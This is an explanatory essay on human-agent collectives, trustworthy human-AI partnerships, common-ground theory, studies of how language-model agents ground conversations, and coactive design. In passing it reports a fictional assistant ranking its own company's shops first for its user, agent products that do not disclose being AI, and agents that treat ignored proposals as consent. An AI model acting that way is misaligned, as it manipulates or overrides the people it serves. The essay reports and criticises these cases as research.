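# Human-agent collectives and trustworthy human-AI partnerships

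## What a human-agent collective is

A human-agent collective (HAC) is a group of people and software agents that pursue both their own goals and shared ones, and in which the lead shifts between people and software. Nicholas Jennings, a computer scientist then at the University of Southampton, and other researchers in Britain developed the idea in the early 2010s. It draws on artificial intelligence, the study of how people use computers, and economics. Some of the same researchers now use a broader term, human-AI partnership.

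Jennings, Moreau and colleagues (2014) explain the idea through the aftermath of a natural disaster. Emergency crews, aid organisations, reporters and local residents are all in the area. Several organisations have brought drones. Some residents have put up sensors, and others post requests for help on social media. (The sensors have a real precedent: two weeks after the Fukushima nuclear accident, people in Japan had built and deployed over 500 Geiger counters and were uploading the readings.)

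In the morning, whoever is free registers and says what they can bring (a vehicle, a drone, medical supplies) and what they would like to do, such as searching the streets near the school. A person or a planning agent then proposes a first plan that groups people, drones and supplies into small teams. A responder can accept it, add a stop along the route, or object that it leaves out a job more important than the ones it includes. The planning agent recomputes the plan to take account of the objections, and the process repeats until everyone agrees.

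The plan usually changes during the day as batteries run down, crews tire and more urgent jobs come in. Teams disband when their job is done, and new ones form. Control also shifts between people and machines. A group of drones might start with orders to photograph a district without interrupting the responders until the job is done. But if a drone cannot manoeuvre into a tight space to view a building, it asks a person for help, and if the pictures seem to show something important, the drones interrupt the responders or ask an online crowd to look. As the operation grows to hundreds of people and machines, the coordinators leave more of the allocation to software, and they take some of it back when its estimates of how tired the crews are or how hard the digging is are wrong.

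### Agents, tools and crowds

In this field, an agent is software, with or without a robot body, that senses its situation and acts on its own towards goals. The classic definition comes from Michael Wooldridge and Nicholas Jennings in 1995. *Agentic AI and Multiagentic* (Botti, 2025) lists the four properties usually associated with it. Autonomy means the agent runs without direct human supervision. Reactivity means it responds in good time to changes around it, and proactivity means it also takes the initiative in pursuing its goals. Social ability means it can communicate, cooperate or compete with other agents and with people.

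Botti's simplest example is a thermostat, which reads the temperature, compares it with a set point and switches the heating on or off. It completes a cycle of perceiving and acting but has little or no social ability, the property that matters most in a collective. In the disaster zone, a drone that flies a perfect route but cannot report that it is stuck would be a poor team member.

Jennings and colleagues point out that people already live with software that, unlike a tool, doesn't wait for commands. An automatic parking system steers while the driver assists, and trading algorithms buy and sell with people in the supporting role. In a human-agent collective, these roles can also swap during an activity. A person called away to something urgent controls the task less closely, and an agent that meets a situation outside its plan hands the decision to a person.

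This also distinguishes a collective from supervisory control, an older engineering arrangement in which a person sets goals for an automated system, watches it run and intervenes when something goes wrong. In that arrangement, the person always stays in charge, even if the machine does nearly all the work.

Crowdsourcing is closer to a human-agent collective because it already combines many people with software. Sometimes people collect observations and a program aggregates them; sometimes a program hands out small jobs, such as reading a distorted word, and collects the answers. But the designers of such systems typically fix in advance who instructs whom, and they rely on a largely static set of skilled volunteers. Jennings and colleagues allow one partial exception, Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace where software can generate tasks and pay a large pool of people to do them.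 In a collective, members decide whether to take part, and who instructs whom depends on the circumstances. The people and the software agents also depend on each other's work, which later designers call interdependence.

Saying that neither humans nor agents are always in charge does not imply that they are equal. In the disaster scenario, agents have real authority because they draw up plans and assign people to jobs, but no agent overrules a coordinator, and the coordinators can step in whenever they see fit. Jennings and colleagues ask when software should override people but leave the question open.

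### Why such systems are hard to build

Most of the difficulty comes from openness. People and agents with different owners can join, so control and information are spread among many parties and no designer oversees the whole. The members may also be self-interested. An aid organisation, a reporter and a resident with a flooded street want different things from the same drone, and some will mislead others to get them. In *Trustworthy Human-AI Partnerships* (2021), Ramchurn, Stein and Jennings describe a case from Haiti, where some people who sent reports through the crisis-mapping platform Ushahidi lied about how many people lived in a settlement, or about their living conditions, to influence where resources went.

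Membership also changes, with some members staying throughout and others joining for an afternoon. What an agent has learned about a volunteer's reliability is of little use once the volunteer leaves. The information varies in quality, from an international agency's survey to readings from a home-made sensor of unknown accuracy. A collective can also meet its targets and still fail if the result is plainly unfair to some of the people in it.

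Jennings and colleagues turn these features into four research challenges.

Under flexible autonomy, the share of control held by people and agents changes with the situation. Determining when control should move is a computational problem, but the paper gives at least as much weight to the human part of flexible autonomy. It argues that people should keep a positive sense of control, and that this requires agents to show what they are doing and why. Software of the time mostly worked out of sight and presented a result, such as a recommendation or a booked appointment, with little of the reasoning behind it.

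Agile teaming means forming and dissolving short-lived teams. Computer scientists already had many algorithms for this in 2014, but most were for teams made up only of software. They handled tens of members, while a collective may have hundreds or thousands. They also assumed that all members had similar computing power and connections, and that everyone knew what everyone else could do and wanted. None of these assumptions holds in a disaster zone. People also tend to like stable teams and to trust those they know, so a schedule that reshuffles them every hour may make them miserable even if it is optimal in theory.

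Incentive engineering means arranging rewards so that what members do for their own reasons also benefits the group. Designers need it because nobody in an open collective can simply give orders. Most earlier theory dealt with money and assumed that participants calculate their best move exactly. Jennings and colleagues use two contests to show the limits of that theory. In the Red Balloon Challenge, run by the American defence research agency DARPA, the winning team paid people both for finding balloons and for recruiting others to look. Essentially the same scheme drew very few volunteers to the MyHeartMap Challenge, which appealed mostly to people's wish to save heart patients. The contests differed in more than motive, so the comparison cannot show why the results differed, but it does show that a reward scheme that works for one cause may not work for another.

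The last challenge is an accountable information infrastructure, which lets people and agents check where a piece of information or a decision came from. It is built around provenance, a record of what information was derived from, who was responsible for it and how it was produced. Earlier provenance research mostly assumed that these records are complete and accurate, as they can be when a computer logs its own operations. A tired volunteer's actions are much harder to capture, and messages that arrive late or out of order leave gaps. Even a complete record is too detailed for anyone to read.

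Better engineering alone will not remove the tension between accountability and privacy, because a record detailed enough to establish who caused a failure also shows what the volunteers did all day. In 2014, Jennings and colleagues objected to the usual form of consent, in which a user agrees once to a long set of terms. They asked for a continuing relationship in which people can see and control how others use their data, but offered no working mechanism for it.

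### ORCHID and HAC-ER

The 2014 article came out of the ORCHID project, which the University of Southampton dates from January 2011 to June 2016. Lowry (2015), writing for the University of Nottingham, reported that it had £10 million in funding, half from the British research council EPSRC and half in matched support from partners, and around 60 researchers from Nottingham, Oxford and Southampton. The partners included the defence company BAE Systems and the disaster-relief charity Rescue Global. UKRI's *Human-Agent Collectives*, the funder's public record of the project, lists 19 applications across energy, citizen science and disaster response. The most ambitious was HAC-ER, a disaster-response prototype with four components. The first combines crowdsourcing with machine learning to turn large numbers of public reports into a heat map of the disaster zone. The second coordinates several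 drones. The third is a planning agent that proposes tasks and partners to responders on the ground, which the team studied in a mixed-reality game called AtomicORCHID. The fourth tracks the provenance of information across the whole system. *HAC-ER* (2015) introduced the prototype, and Ramchurn, Huynh and colleagues described it in full in *A Disaster Response System based on Human-Agent Collectives* (2016), using evidence from workshops, laboratory studies and field trials. They validated each component separately against a baseline and also evaluated the whole system. In *Human-Agent Collectives*, a set of lecture slides from 2015, Jennings said that the deployments had shown only parts of the vision and that joining them into a whole still needed work.

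### From collectives to trustworthy partnerships

By 2021 the focus had shifted from how to build such systems to whether people should rely on them. Ramchurn and colleagues call a human-AI partnership trustworthy by design if its people and machines can rely on each other, organise themselves to use each other's strengths and make up for each other's weaknesses, and can be held to account by others for what they do. Partnership here is broader than teamwork because it includes cases where the parties' aims diverge and each may influence the other's decisions, deliberately or not.

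In one of their two fictional examples, Sarah has a digital assistant called Alice, and George, a client, has one called Bob, run by a rival company. Sarah asks Alice to arrange a coffee with George. George has restricted what Bob may share, so Bob releases only the times when George is free. Alice finds from past meetings that George likes to meet downtown and sends a list of coffee shops there, with its own company's shops at the top. Bob accepts the first one. George dislikes that company, so he calls Sarah, moves the meeting and tells Bob never to book the place again.

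No agent in this story malfunctions. Alice's ranking served the company behind Alice, Bob lacked a preference that George had never stated, and Sarah may not know that a retailer is shaping her choices. In the 2014 scenario the self-interested parties were members of the collective, whereas here one of them acts through an agent that is supposed to work for somebody else. The remedies all have drawbacks. An assistant can learn preferences, but slowly. It can also ask for confirmation before every decision or make the user type everything in, but either can irritate people enough to end the partnership.

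"Trustworthy human-AI partnerships" also criticizes its authors' own earlier framework for not considering the ethical and regulatory problems of reducing people's autonomy or tracking their activity. The framework also didn't explicitly address how a collective should handle human or machine failures. The paper illustrates the danger with the crash of Air France flight 447, which neither a faulty part nor a faulty pilot fully explains. System failures combined with poor crew coordination, the pilots' trouble making sense of the sensor data, and their difficulty flying without automated help.

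Their other story is about failure. After an earthquake in Italy, David launches a swarm of 1,000 small drones while his colleague Tom drives out to check whether a supermarket could be used to hand out food. Tom asks the drones to scout for him, but a fire breaks out nearby and the swarm loses a third of its units in that area. Tom denies that the loss is his fault, and David had never approved sending the drones anywhere dangerous. The swarm gave Tom no forecast of where his request would send it, so he could not weigh the risk.

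The story also shows a weakness in the definition. As worded, it says machines as well as people should answer for their actions, yet when Ramchurn and colleagues ask who is at fault, they want to trace the crash back to a decision by David or Tom. They seem to have little choice, since reprimanding a swarm would achieve nothing. For machines, then, accountability seems to mean traceability. Of the gaps, the paper addresses failures more than ethics and regulation, which it names but mostly leaves to other research communities.

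### What "agent" means since language models

All of these papers predate the spread of agents built on large language models, the technology behind ChatGPT and its competitors. *Agentic Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) describes these as the third kind of agent to be developed. The first kind followed hand-written rules and failed in situations the rules didn't cover, and the second learned by trial and error. In the third, a language model does the reasoning, and developers connect it to memory and software tools. Developers now focus on writing instructions and building these connections instead of training a policy for each task. A language-model agent can often take on a job that nobody specifically built it for, whereas ORCHID's planning agent was built to allocate rescue tasks.

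Botti thinks that much of the new vocabulary relabels old ideas. He argues that what companies sell as "agentic AI" is mostly the intelligent agent of the 1990s, and that its promoters overlook decades of work on how agents negotiate, coordinate and establish trust. He has a good case about the concepts, even if the way of building agents has changed. The word "agent" has also become looser. *Forms of LLM-Integrated Applications from LLM-Chats to Autonomous AI Agent System* (2026) defines an AI agent as any component that takes a prompt and returns a response, with or without access to tools. Unlike the 1995 definition, this would include a program that senses nothing beyond its prompt and takes no action in the world.

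*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 30 widely used products, uses a stricter working standard. To qualify, a system had to do most of a task by itself but rely on its user for critical decisions. It also had to pursue a broadly stated goal through at least three tool calls of its own, have write access to a computer, and handle vague instructions across a range of tasks. This list adds generality to the properties from the 1990s and drops social ability.

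That is an awkward omission for collectives. Staufer and colleagues found that most of the 30 products do not disclose by default, to users or to third parties, that they are AI. *LLM-Based Human-Agent Collaboration and Interaction Systems* (2025) argues that such agents still frequently need people for missing information, corrections and oversight. But the mix of members may differ from the one Jennings and colleagues had in mind. They worried about coordinating agents with little in common, whereas nearly all the products in the index run on three families of models, GPT, Claude and Gemini. A future collective could therefore contain dozens of agents from different companies that share the same blind spots.

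## What people and machines need in order to act jointly

The disaster scenario assumes a lot of coordination. When a drone sends a responder a request to check a building it cannot get close to, the responder has to know which building matters and why, and the planning software needs a signal that someone has accepted the job. One account of what this coordination requires began with the study of conversation. In *Using Language* (1996), the psychologist Herbert Clark treated talk as a joint activity, which people can do only by coordinating with each other. A duet is another example. Two musicians who play the same piece in separate rooms are each playing a solo, even if their parts would fit together, because neither can adjust to the other.

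*Common Ground and Coordination in Joint Activity* (Klein, Feltovich and colleagues, 2004) applies Clark's ideas to teamwork in general. It also covers relay races, road traffic and high-school football coaching, because an ordinary conversation has no plan to follow and needs no split-second timing. In this account, an activity is joint if the parties intend to work together and what each does depends on what the others do. Two researchers who each write half of an article and paste the halves together are only working in parallel. The parties don't need a common goal, though. Drivers on a motorway are heading for different places but coordinate so that each arrives safely. The theory therefore suits human-agent collectives, whose members often have different goals.

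### The conditions for joint activity

Joint activity depends on an agreement to coordinate, which Klein and colleagues call the Basic Compact. People rarely state it, but by joining in, each party commits to putting aside some short-term goals, helping to clear up misunderstandings and warning the others before dropping out. Even two people arguing furiously keep to such a compact for as long as they want the argument to continue.

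Their main example is a convoy, which they adapt from the AI researchers Philip Cohen and Hector Levesque. Bob wants to follow Alice's car home from a party because he doesn't know the way. If Alice has agreed to this, she drives more slowly than usual and passes up a shorter route that would be hard to follow. But suppose a friend made the arrangement and Bob isn't sure that Alice agreed. When she turns down one side street after another, he may decide that she is lost and drive off on his own, while she circles back to look for him.

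The parties also have to be able to predict each other. Bob can follow Alice only if he has a rough idea of what she will do at the next junction. Shared routines help, partly because they make silence informative: if a colleague would normally report a problem, no report suggests that there is no problem. Each party must also be directable, which means that the others can get it to change course when conditions change. (Later designers added observability to predictability and directability and made all three into design requirements.)

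The last condition is common ground, the knowledge, beliefs and assumptions that the parties share and rely on to coordinate. It lets people understand each other with few words. A relay runner who shouts "stick" doesn't have to tell the next runner to reach back for the baton. In one operation that Klein and colleagues describe, a senior anaesthetist returned to the room, glanced at the monitors and remarked that the patient's heart was racing. The junior anaesthetist replied that this was better than a slow heart. The senior understood from this that the heart rate had dropped earlier, and the two could start looking for the cause.

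### How common ground is built and lost

People start a joint activity with some common ground, such as their training, the conventions of their trade and what they know about each other. They add to it as they work, because each sees what the others do and remembers how the group handled earlier problems. The state of the work also adds to their common ground, as the pieces on a chessboard show both players where the game stands.

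Teams maintain common ground by giving reminders, updating anyone who was busy elsewhere, and watching for signs that somebody has lost track. How much checking they need depends on the stakes. A nod is enough in small talk, but people negotiating a contract will want to go over the wording.

Clark describes a ladder of four steps in which the recipient notices a message, takes in its contents, understands it and acts on it. Someone who acts sensibly on a message has almost certainly read it, so it is fairly safe to infer the earlier steps from a later one. Assuming that the later steps have followed from an earlier one is risky, because a message that has arrived may still be unread or misunderstood. A shared screen doesn't remove this risk. In one army exercise, a critical event appeared on a large map that the whole staff could see, yet the brigade commander still radioed a subordinate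 to point it out. The system could not show him whether the subordinate had noticed it.

Klein and colleagues illustrate the risk with a flight from Dallas to Miami. The airline's dispatcher noticed a line of thunderstorms ahead and arranged a new route with the captain and the air traffic controllers. He then turned to the 30 or so other aircraft he was responsible for. Controllers at the next centre rejected the new route and put the aircraft back on the old one. The captain accepted because he assumed they knew about the storms, but they had incomplete weather data for that area and were concentrating on traffic along Florida's east coast. The dispatcher could have explained the reason for the new route, but he didn't know that the controllers had rejected it. The aircraft was trapped south of the storms and circled until it ran low on fuel. The crew then flew through the bad weather to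 land in Miami.

All three parties had talked to somebody, and each assumed that the others understood the situation the same way. Klein and colleagues call this pattern the Fundamental Common Ground Breakdown. One party wrongly believes that another knows something. The second party doesn't realize that they ought to know it, so they never ask, and the first takes the lack of questions as confirmation. The first party then misreads the other's actions and explains away the oddities, until something happens that makes no sense to them.

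Sometimes a team catches the error in time. In another case, Gary asked an assistant to send a colleague the presentation he had given in Scotland, so that the colleague could repeat it in Vienna. The assistant sent the slides but not the handouts for the exercise, because nobody had told her that "the presentation" included them. Gary found out the day before the trip, when he dropped in and was surprised to see his colleague still preparing material.

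Klein and colleagues doubt that having people report back what they have understood would have helped much here, since the assistant had no reason to think her understanding needed checking. Gary would have done better to tell her the purpose of the request, which was for the colleague to run the same session in Vienna. Klein and colleagues also think that no procedure can prevent such breakdowns altogether. People lose common ground as a situation changes and they see different parts of it, so teams have to keep repairing it.

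### Ten challenges for machines

A shorter article, *Ten Challenges for Making Automation a Team Player in Joint Human-Agent Activity* (Klein, Woods and colleagues, 2004), turns this theory into a list of requirements for software and robots. The table groups the challenges by what they require of a machine, with their original numbers in brackets.

| What the machine must do | Challenges | Type |
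|---|---|---|
| Keep an agreement | Enter into a basic compact (1); negotiate goals (7); treat plans as provisional and open to discussion (8) | Technical |
| Let others read and steer it | Act predictably (3); accept direction (4); show its status and intentions (5) | Technical |
| Read its partners | Model what they intend and how they are getting on (2); interpret their signals (6) | Technical |
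| Use others' effort sparingly | Direct attention without flooding people with messages (9); keep coordination cheap (10) | 9 is both technical and about cost; 10 is about cost |

By 2004, software agents could keep simple agreements among themselves. Some used formal models of shared intentions, so an agent that failed would notify the rest of its team. Agreements with people are harder because they depend on what the person knows. Klein and colleagues give the example of a navigation service that could find the fastest or shortest route but not the least confusing one, because it would need information about which streets and landmarks the driver would recognise.

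The best evidence for the second group, on reading and steering machines, comes from aircraft cockpits. Nadine Sarter and David Woods put 18 experienced pilots in a flight simulator and had them program altitude limits for a landing. Air traffic control then changed the runway. When the pilots entered the new runway, the flight computer deleted the altitude limits, which a human co-pilot would have known still applied. The only sign was that two indications vanished from the display. Four pilots never noticed or never understood what had happened. The other 14 noticed, but 12 of them were too late to keep the aircraft within the limits.

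One way to keep agents directable is to set policies, which are limits on an agent's behaviour that people can change while it is running. Separate software enforces these policies, so a faulty agent cannot bypass them. Some of the challenges conflict with each other. For example, an agent that adapts to its user's working style becomes harder to predict, and the user may then be reluctant to adapt in return.

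In 2004, machines were worst at interpreting their partners' behavior. Few could tell what a pause or a change of pace meant, and Woods doubted that machines would ever do this as well as people.

The remaining challenges concern the burdens of coordination. People lose time waiting for each other and handing over work, and they waste effort when they haven't yet heard about a change of plan. Faults are also harder to trace when many parties are involved. A relay team could divide 400 metres among 24 fresh runners instead of four, but it would lose more time in the handovers than it gained from faster running.

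Automation can make coordination harder by communicating too little or too much. If ice builds up on a wing, an autopilot may compensate without any visible sign until it nears its limit, and the crew then has to take over an aircraft that is already hard to control. Alarms are the usual solution, but fixed thresholds tend to trigger them too early or too late, and people often switch off alarms that keep sounding. Sarter and her colleagues had more success with signals that pilots could feel, which didn't interrupt their other tasks. People also time their interruptions. Before interrupting a colleague, controllers at NASA's Johnson Space Center would listen to the colleague's voice channel to judge how busy they were.

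### Do language-model agents build common ground?

Language models can hold a conversation, so they could in principle build common ground as people do, by asking questions and correcting misunderstandings. In *Navigating Rifts in Human-LLM Grounding*, Shaikh, Mozannar and colleagues (2025) studied how often models did this in logs from WildChat and Bing Chat. A language model labelled each turn, and the researchers checked a sample by hand. Users asked for clarification in 6% of their turns, compared with 2% for the models. Users also asked about 16 times as many follow-up questions as the models did.

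The gap in clarification is weaker evidence than it looks, because it compares users with assistants. Shaikh and colleagues also analysed conversations in which a person played the assistant. Like the models, these human assistants asked for clarification in only 2% of their turns, though the tasks differed, so the comparison is rough. The models differed much more clearly in how much they said, giving more than the user had reasonably asked for in 45% of their turns, compared with 5% for the human assistants.

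Shaikh and colleagues also built a test called RIFTS from 1,740 opening requests to chatbots. Some were clear and others were vague, such as a block of code with no question. Depending on the request, the right response was to ask for clarification, ask a follow-up question or just answer. Guessing would score 33%, but seven models from 2024 and early 2025 averaged 23%. They handled the clear requests almost perfectly but asked the right kind of question for only about 2% of the others.

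A simple fix helped a great deal. The researchers trained a program to predict which requests would cause trouble, and had it add an instruction to ask a question when needed. This raised a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, to 54%. The result somewhat overstates the benefit, because a similar program had helped select the test requests. Still, it suggests that the models could ask questions, and that their main problem was not doing so unless told to.

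Assistants now ask questions more often, but this creates a different problem. In *Is That Clear?* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), 180 people made everyday decisions, such as choosing a smart lock, with an assistant. Half answered two questions about their preferences before the assistant responded, and the other half got a response straight away. Each person saw three responses, two of which broke a requirement stated in the task. For instance, one recommended a lock with a two-week delivery time when the user needed it installed within a week.

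People who had answered questions felt better understood, but they spent an average of 55 seconds reviewing each answer, compared with 81 seconds in the other group. They accepted 60% of answers unchanged, compared with 46%, and 52% of faulty answers, compared with 39%. They were also more likely to accept an answer when the error concerned something the assistant had asked about (60%) than when it did not (43%). People seem to have reasoned up Clark's ladder, assuming that because the assistant had asked about installation, it had got the installation right. But the questions also produced answers that better suited each person's preferences, which could explain the results too, and the experiment cannot separate the effect of being asked from the effect of a better fit.

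Everyday advice takes only a few turns, but the puzzle in *A Benchmark to Assess Common Ground in Human-AI Collaboration* (Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley, 2026) requires sustained coordination. A Helper sees a target pattern of four pieces and tells a Worker how to build it from a set of 24, many of which look alike. Forty people each solved a practice puzzle and then four more with OpenAI's GPT-4.1. Half played the Helper and half the Worker. In half the pairs, the Helper could see the Worker's board.

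Pairs solved significantly more puzzles when the Helper could see the board, as in earlier studies of human pairs. But human pairs talk more when they lose the shared view, to make up for what they cannot see, and they improve with practice. The pairs with GPT-4.1 made fewer clarifications and repairs without the shared view, and their accuracy did not improve from one puzzle to the next. Two examples from the logs may explain why. When one person asked whether a placement was right, GPT-4.1 replied that it couldn't see the board and moved on to the next piece. Another person had to ask for the same piece to be rotated again in the next puzzle.

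The people did adapt to the model, and some started using its identification numbers for the pieces, even though these were harder to remember than descriptions like "the spiral". The study was small, with ten people in each combination of role and view, and it had no human pairs of its own for comparison. GPT-4.1 is also well behind current models, so these results are best read as describing an earlier generation.

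Agents with long-term memory have to preserve common ground for weeks. *Knowing the User Is Not Knowing What We Established* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agents remember what a user has agreed to. In one example, an assistant offers to turn down cold sales pitches from now on. The user accepts the offer in one version and ignores it in another. When a pitch arrives weeks later, the assistant should turn it down if the user accepted and ask otherwise. An agent scores only if it gets both versions right, so one that always acts or always asks scores zero.

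Across 160 scenarios, the best combination of model and memory system got 23% of these pairs right. Models given the full conversation history scored only 3% to 14%. When Chen and colleagues added the assistant's past proposals to one system's memory without saying whether the user had accepted them, the system carried out 53% of the proposals the user had ignored, up from 26%. It treated silence as consent, which is another example of the Fundamental Common Ground Breakdown.

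Recording whether the user had accepted each proposal raised DeepSeek's score from 7% to 41% and Qwen's from 9% to 34%, but Gemini's stayed near zero. All the models were small or fast versions, and the conversations were artificial, so the best current agents may do better with real users. None of these four studies measured whether an agent announces what it is about to do, which is what the pilots needed the flight computer to do.

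### Can a machine enter into an agreement?

The computer scientist William Clancey objected in 2004 to calling joint work between people and agents collaboration. According to Klein and colleagues, he argued that agents pursue goals someone has constructed for them, whereas real collaboration requires a kind of consciousness that allows a participant to have a personal project. He preferred to call agents assistants. The idea of a compact gives his objection some force, because each party is supposed to put aside some of its own goals, and a program with no goals of its own has none to put aside.

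Klein and colleagues thought that no existing or foreseeable machine could enter fully into a compact with people, although some might one day manage a diminished version, much as a young child can join a team while taking everything literally and anticipating little. They still defended the language of teamwork on practical grounds, because thinking in those terms might lead designers to build machines that surprise people less. Engineers don't need to copy every feature of human teams.

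One can extend this reply by saying that functional equivalents are enough. Bob needs Alice to slow down at junctions and to signal before she leaves the convoy, however she feels about it. If a machine reliably does the same, its partner can plan around it, whatever is going on inside. This is a good answer for most practical purposes, but only if the machine performs the function, and fluent language makes that hard to judge. Poelitz and colleagues point out that a model can appear to be building common ground just by repeating its partner's words. Shaikh and colleagues likewise say that their terms for these exchanges do not imply that language models understand anything.

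A better test is what an agent does later, when the agreement should affect its behaviour. By that standard, the agents that Chen and colleagues tested lacked a working equivalent, since they often could not tell an agreement from an ignored suggestion. These agents need a written record of agreements that people can usually leave unspoken, and software around the model may be able to supply part of what is missing. Klein, Woods and colleagues hoped that researchers would develop restricted compacts suited to machines, and the Grounding Layer that Chen and colleagues propose comes close to one. It records whether the user accepted each arrangement and checks that record before the agent does anything consequential. Chen and colleagues report that it improved every combination they tried, without any change to the underlying models.

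## Designing for interdependence: the coactive method

Klein, Woods and colleagues listed what a machine must do to be a good team member, but they gave designers no procedure for working out what to build for a particular job. Matthew Johnson and others at the Florida Institute for Human and Machine Cognition (IHMC) developed such a procedure, called coactive design, in the early 2010s with researchers in California and the Netherlands. The designer writes down what each party needs from the others at every step of the work, then builds the machine and its controls around those needs. Its inventors wanted to replace the older approach of dividing a task between person and machine, then grading the machine by how much it can do alone.

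### Dividing the work and grading the machine

The older approach dates to 1951, when the psychologist Paul Fitts and his colleagues, writing about air traffic control, listed what people and machines each do better. A designer could then break a job into functions and assign each one to people or machines, whichever suited it better.

In 1978, Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank were studying remotely operated underwater robots. Nobody could yet build one that did the whole job by itself, so they described a scale of options between fully manual and fully automatic control. Later authors condensed this scale into a list of ten levels.

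Suppose a drone and its operator have to choose which building to photograph next. At level 1, the operator chooses without help. At level 4, the software suggests one building, and at level 5 it sends the drone there if the operator approves. Level 6 gives the operator a limited time to veto the choice. At level 7, the drone goes and then tells the operator, and at level 10 it decides everything and ignores the operator.

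Sheridan, Raja Parasuraman and Christopher Wickens published a refined version of the scheme in 2000, which applies the levels separately to four types of work: acquiring information, analysing it, deciding and acting. A drone could then be highly automated in collecting pictures but leave nearly all decisions about them to a person.

Robot designers widely adopted the ten levels, and Sheridan remarked in 2000 that people had taken the descriptions "more seriously than were expected". The original table covered a single decision, but later designers applied the levels to whole jobs involving teams of people and machines.

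### What the levels leave out

The main objection is that changing the machine's role also changes the person's work. Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues (2011) illustrate this in *Beyond Cooperative Robotics* with a computer that lists the options when a person asks and picks one when the person asks again. A designer might have the computer pick without waiting for the second request to increase automation, but the person would then no longer see the options and would lose a chance to steer the choice. Researchers use the term "substitution myth" for the assumption that a machine can take over part of a job without changing the rest.

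The levels are also less of a scale than they seem. A computer that only lists options ranks low, yet a person with no other source of information depends entirely on its list. The word "autonomy" can also mean either self-sufficiency (the ability to work without help) or self-directedness (freedom from outside control). A machine that can do every part of a task but acts only on request is fully self-sufficient but not at all self-directed, and a middling score on one scale hides this difference.

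How autonomous a machine is also depends on how broadly one defines its task, and almost any machine counts as fully autonomous if the task is narrow enough. In the Urban Challenge, a DARPA race for driverless cars, some vehicles could follow a road but could not cope with traffic. They were only partly autonomous in the race, but would have been fully autonomous if the task had been to follow an empty road.

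Johnson and colleagues also found a gap in the original 1978 table. At level 6, the computer informs the person in plenty of time to stop it, but the table includes no function for stopping it. They think the function is missing because the scheme treats the work as a sequence of separate steps, even though the person has to watch while the computer acts.

### The defence of levels

There is still a reasonable case for using levels. The US National Academies' review *Human-AI Teaming* (2022) cites considerable research showing that people's workload, performance and situation awareness (their grasp of what is going on) depend on which part of a task a machine takes over. Wickens (2017), in *Automation Stages & Levels, 20 Years After*, defends a model that treats the degree of automation as a trade-off. Roughly, more automation helps people while it works but leaves them less prepared when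 it fails.

Wickens was replying to David Kaber, an engineer who had questioned how useful the levels are in design. Kaber accepted that experiments had given inconsistent results, but he found the levels handy and didn't want designers to abandon them before they had a replacement.

Jamieson and Skraaning, in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, disagree with Kaber because they doubt that a model with poor predictions is useful at all. They re-examined a 2014 meta-analysis of 18 experiments that had supported the trade-off, and found that only four used anyone other than students. They compared these four with their own experiment, in which licensed operators worked in a full-scale nuclear power plant simulator. The correlation between the degree of automation and routine performance was strongly negative in one of the five studies (−0.82), perfectly positive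 in another and zero in the other three.

Five studies are too few to support a firm conclusion, and Jamieson and Skraaning themselves have doubts about the ranking method behind these figures. Still, such scattered results would not help an engineer choose a level for a control room. Jamieson and Skraaning accept that the levels may predict performance better in simple tasks that a student can learn in a few hours.

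Practitioners also disagree about whether levels of automation are useful. Several airlines wrote rigid levels into their policies for pilots but later dropped them, because pilots combine the autopilot, the automatic throttle and other functions in ways that don't fit a single scale. At a 2014 workshop on automated oil drilling, a speaker asked whether anyone found the levels useful, and nobody said yes. The car industry, by contrast, has adopted a six-level scale for automated driving, although the scale excludes automatic emergency braking and lane-keeping assistance.

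Researchers disagree about levels of automation partly because they use them for different purposes. The levels quickly show who has the final say on a single decision, which may be why researchers such as Vu, Haase and colleagues (2025) still draw on them. Endsley's *Situation awareness and the future of automation* takes a middle position, in which the level is one design choice among several and can change during the work. But two designers could agree on level 6 for the same drone and build very different controls, because the level doesn't specify what the operator needs to see before using the veto. Coactive design is meant to specify this. However, Jamieson and Skraaning warn against replacing levels with any other single idea, including teamwork.

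### Hard and soft interdependence

The method relies on a few definitions from *Coactive Design* (Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues, 2014). Capacity is everything a party needs to do an activity competently by itself, including knowledge, skills, abilities and resources. A robot that fetches a drink has to know where the refrigerator is, be able to open it, and have enough battery power for the trip. A party is dependent when it lacks some of the required capacity in a given situation, so the same robot could become dependent during the day as its battery runs down.

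Interdependence is the set of complementary relationships that the parties use to manage their dependencies in a joint activity. Johnson and colleagues compare it to a train, where the engine moves the wagon and the wagon holds the cargo, so neither can transport the cargo alone. Without this shared job, the relationship disappears because the engine could leave without the wagon.

Some dependencies are hard, meaning the activity cannot go ahead unless somebody provides what is missing. If a robot can lift only 50 pounds, it needs help with anything heavier. Others are soft, meaning a person or machine could manage alone, but help would make the work faster or more reliable. A colleague who says "I'm running late" or mentions that it has started to rain is meeting a soft dependency. Johnson and colleagues believe that great teams differ from good ones mainly in how well they handle this kind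 of help, though they base this on their own observations and report no measurements.

Meeting one dependency often creates another. A guide dog helps a blind person navigate, but the person then needs a way to tell the dog where to go. This second need exists only as long as the person relies on the dog. Likewise, a responder who can ask a drone to look inside a building also needs a way to show it which window to look through. A designer who adds a useful feature therefore has to check what new needs it creates.

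### Observability, predictability and directability

Once designers know which relationships they want to support, they can derive requirements from them. Johnson and colleagues group these requirements under observability, predictability and directability (OPD), which draw on the ten challenges for team automation. Each applies to both the human and the agent.

Observability means that a party lets others see the relevant parts of its status and of what it knows about the team, the task and the surroundings. The party must also be able to notice and interpret the signals it receives. For example, a drone should show its battery level, but it may also need to detect that the operator has stopped responding.

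Predictability means acting consistently enough for others to plan around, and taking their likely actions into account. An agreement made in advance can be enough, as can an on-screen symbol that the operator has learned to read, so predictability doesn't require a sophisticated model of the partner.

Directability means being able to influence others and be influenced by them. This includes commands, suggestions and warnings. A drone that warns its operator about a power line is directing the operator, even though it has no authority to give orders.

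The designer should aim for sufficient OPD, meaning enough for the parties to carry out the relationships the design is supposed to support. More of each quality is not always better, since an operator who can see the speed of every motor may miss the one warning that matters.

A robot Terrence Fong built for his doctoral research in 2001 is a simple example. It could avoid obstacles but not always tell whether one was passable. When it was unsure, it sent a picture to a handheld computer and asked the person a yes-or-no question. The picture showed the person what they needed to see, and their answer changed what the robot did. The robot also had to ask reliably before going ahead. If no answer came in time, it decided for itself, so the person's help was a soft dependency.

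Fong designed his system so that a person could make up for the robot's weaknesses. Johnson and colleagues extend this idea so that a robot can also help a person perceive, plan or act. They also extend it beyond perception and reasoning to every part of the work, including physical action. Between people, such help can be as simple as holding a door open for somebody who could have opened it.

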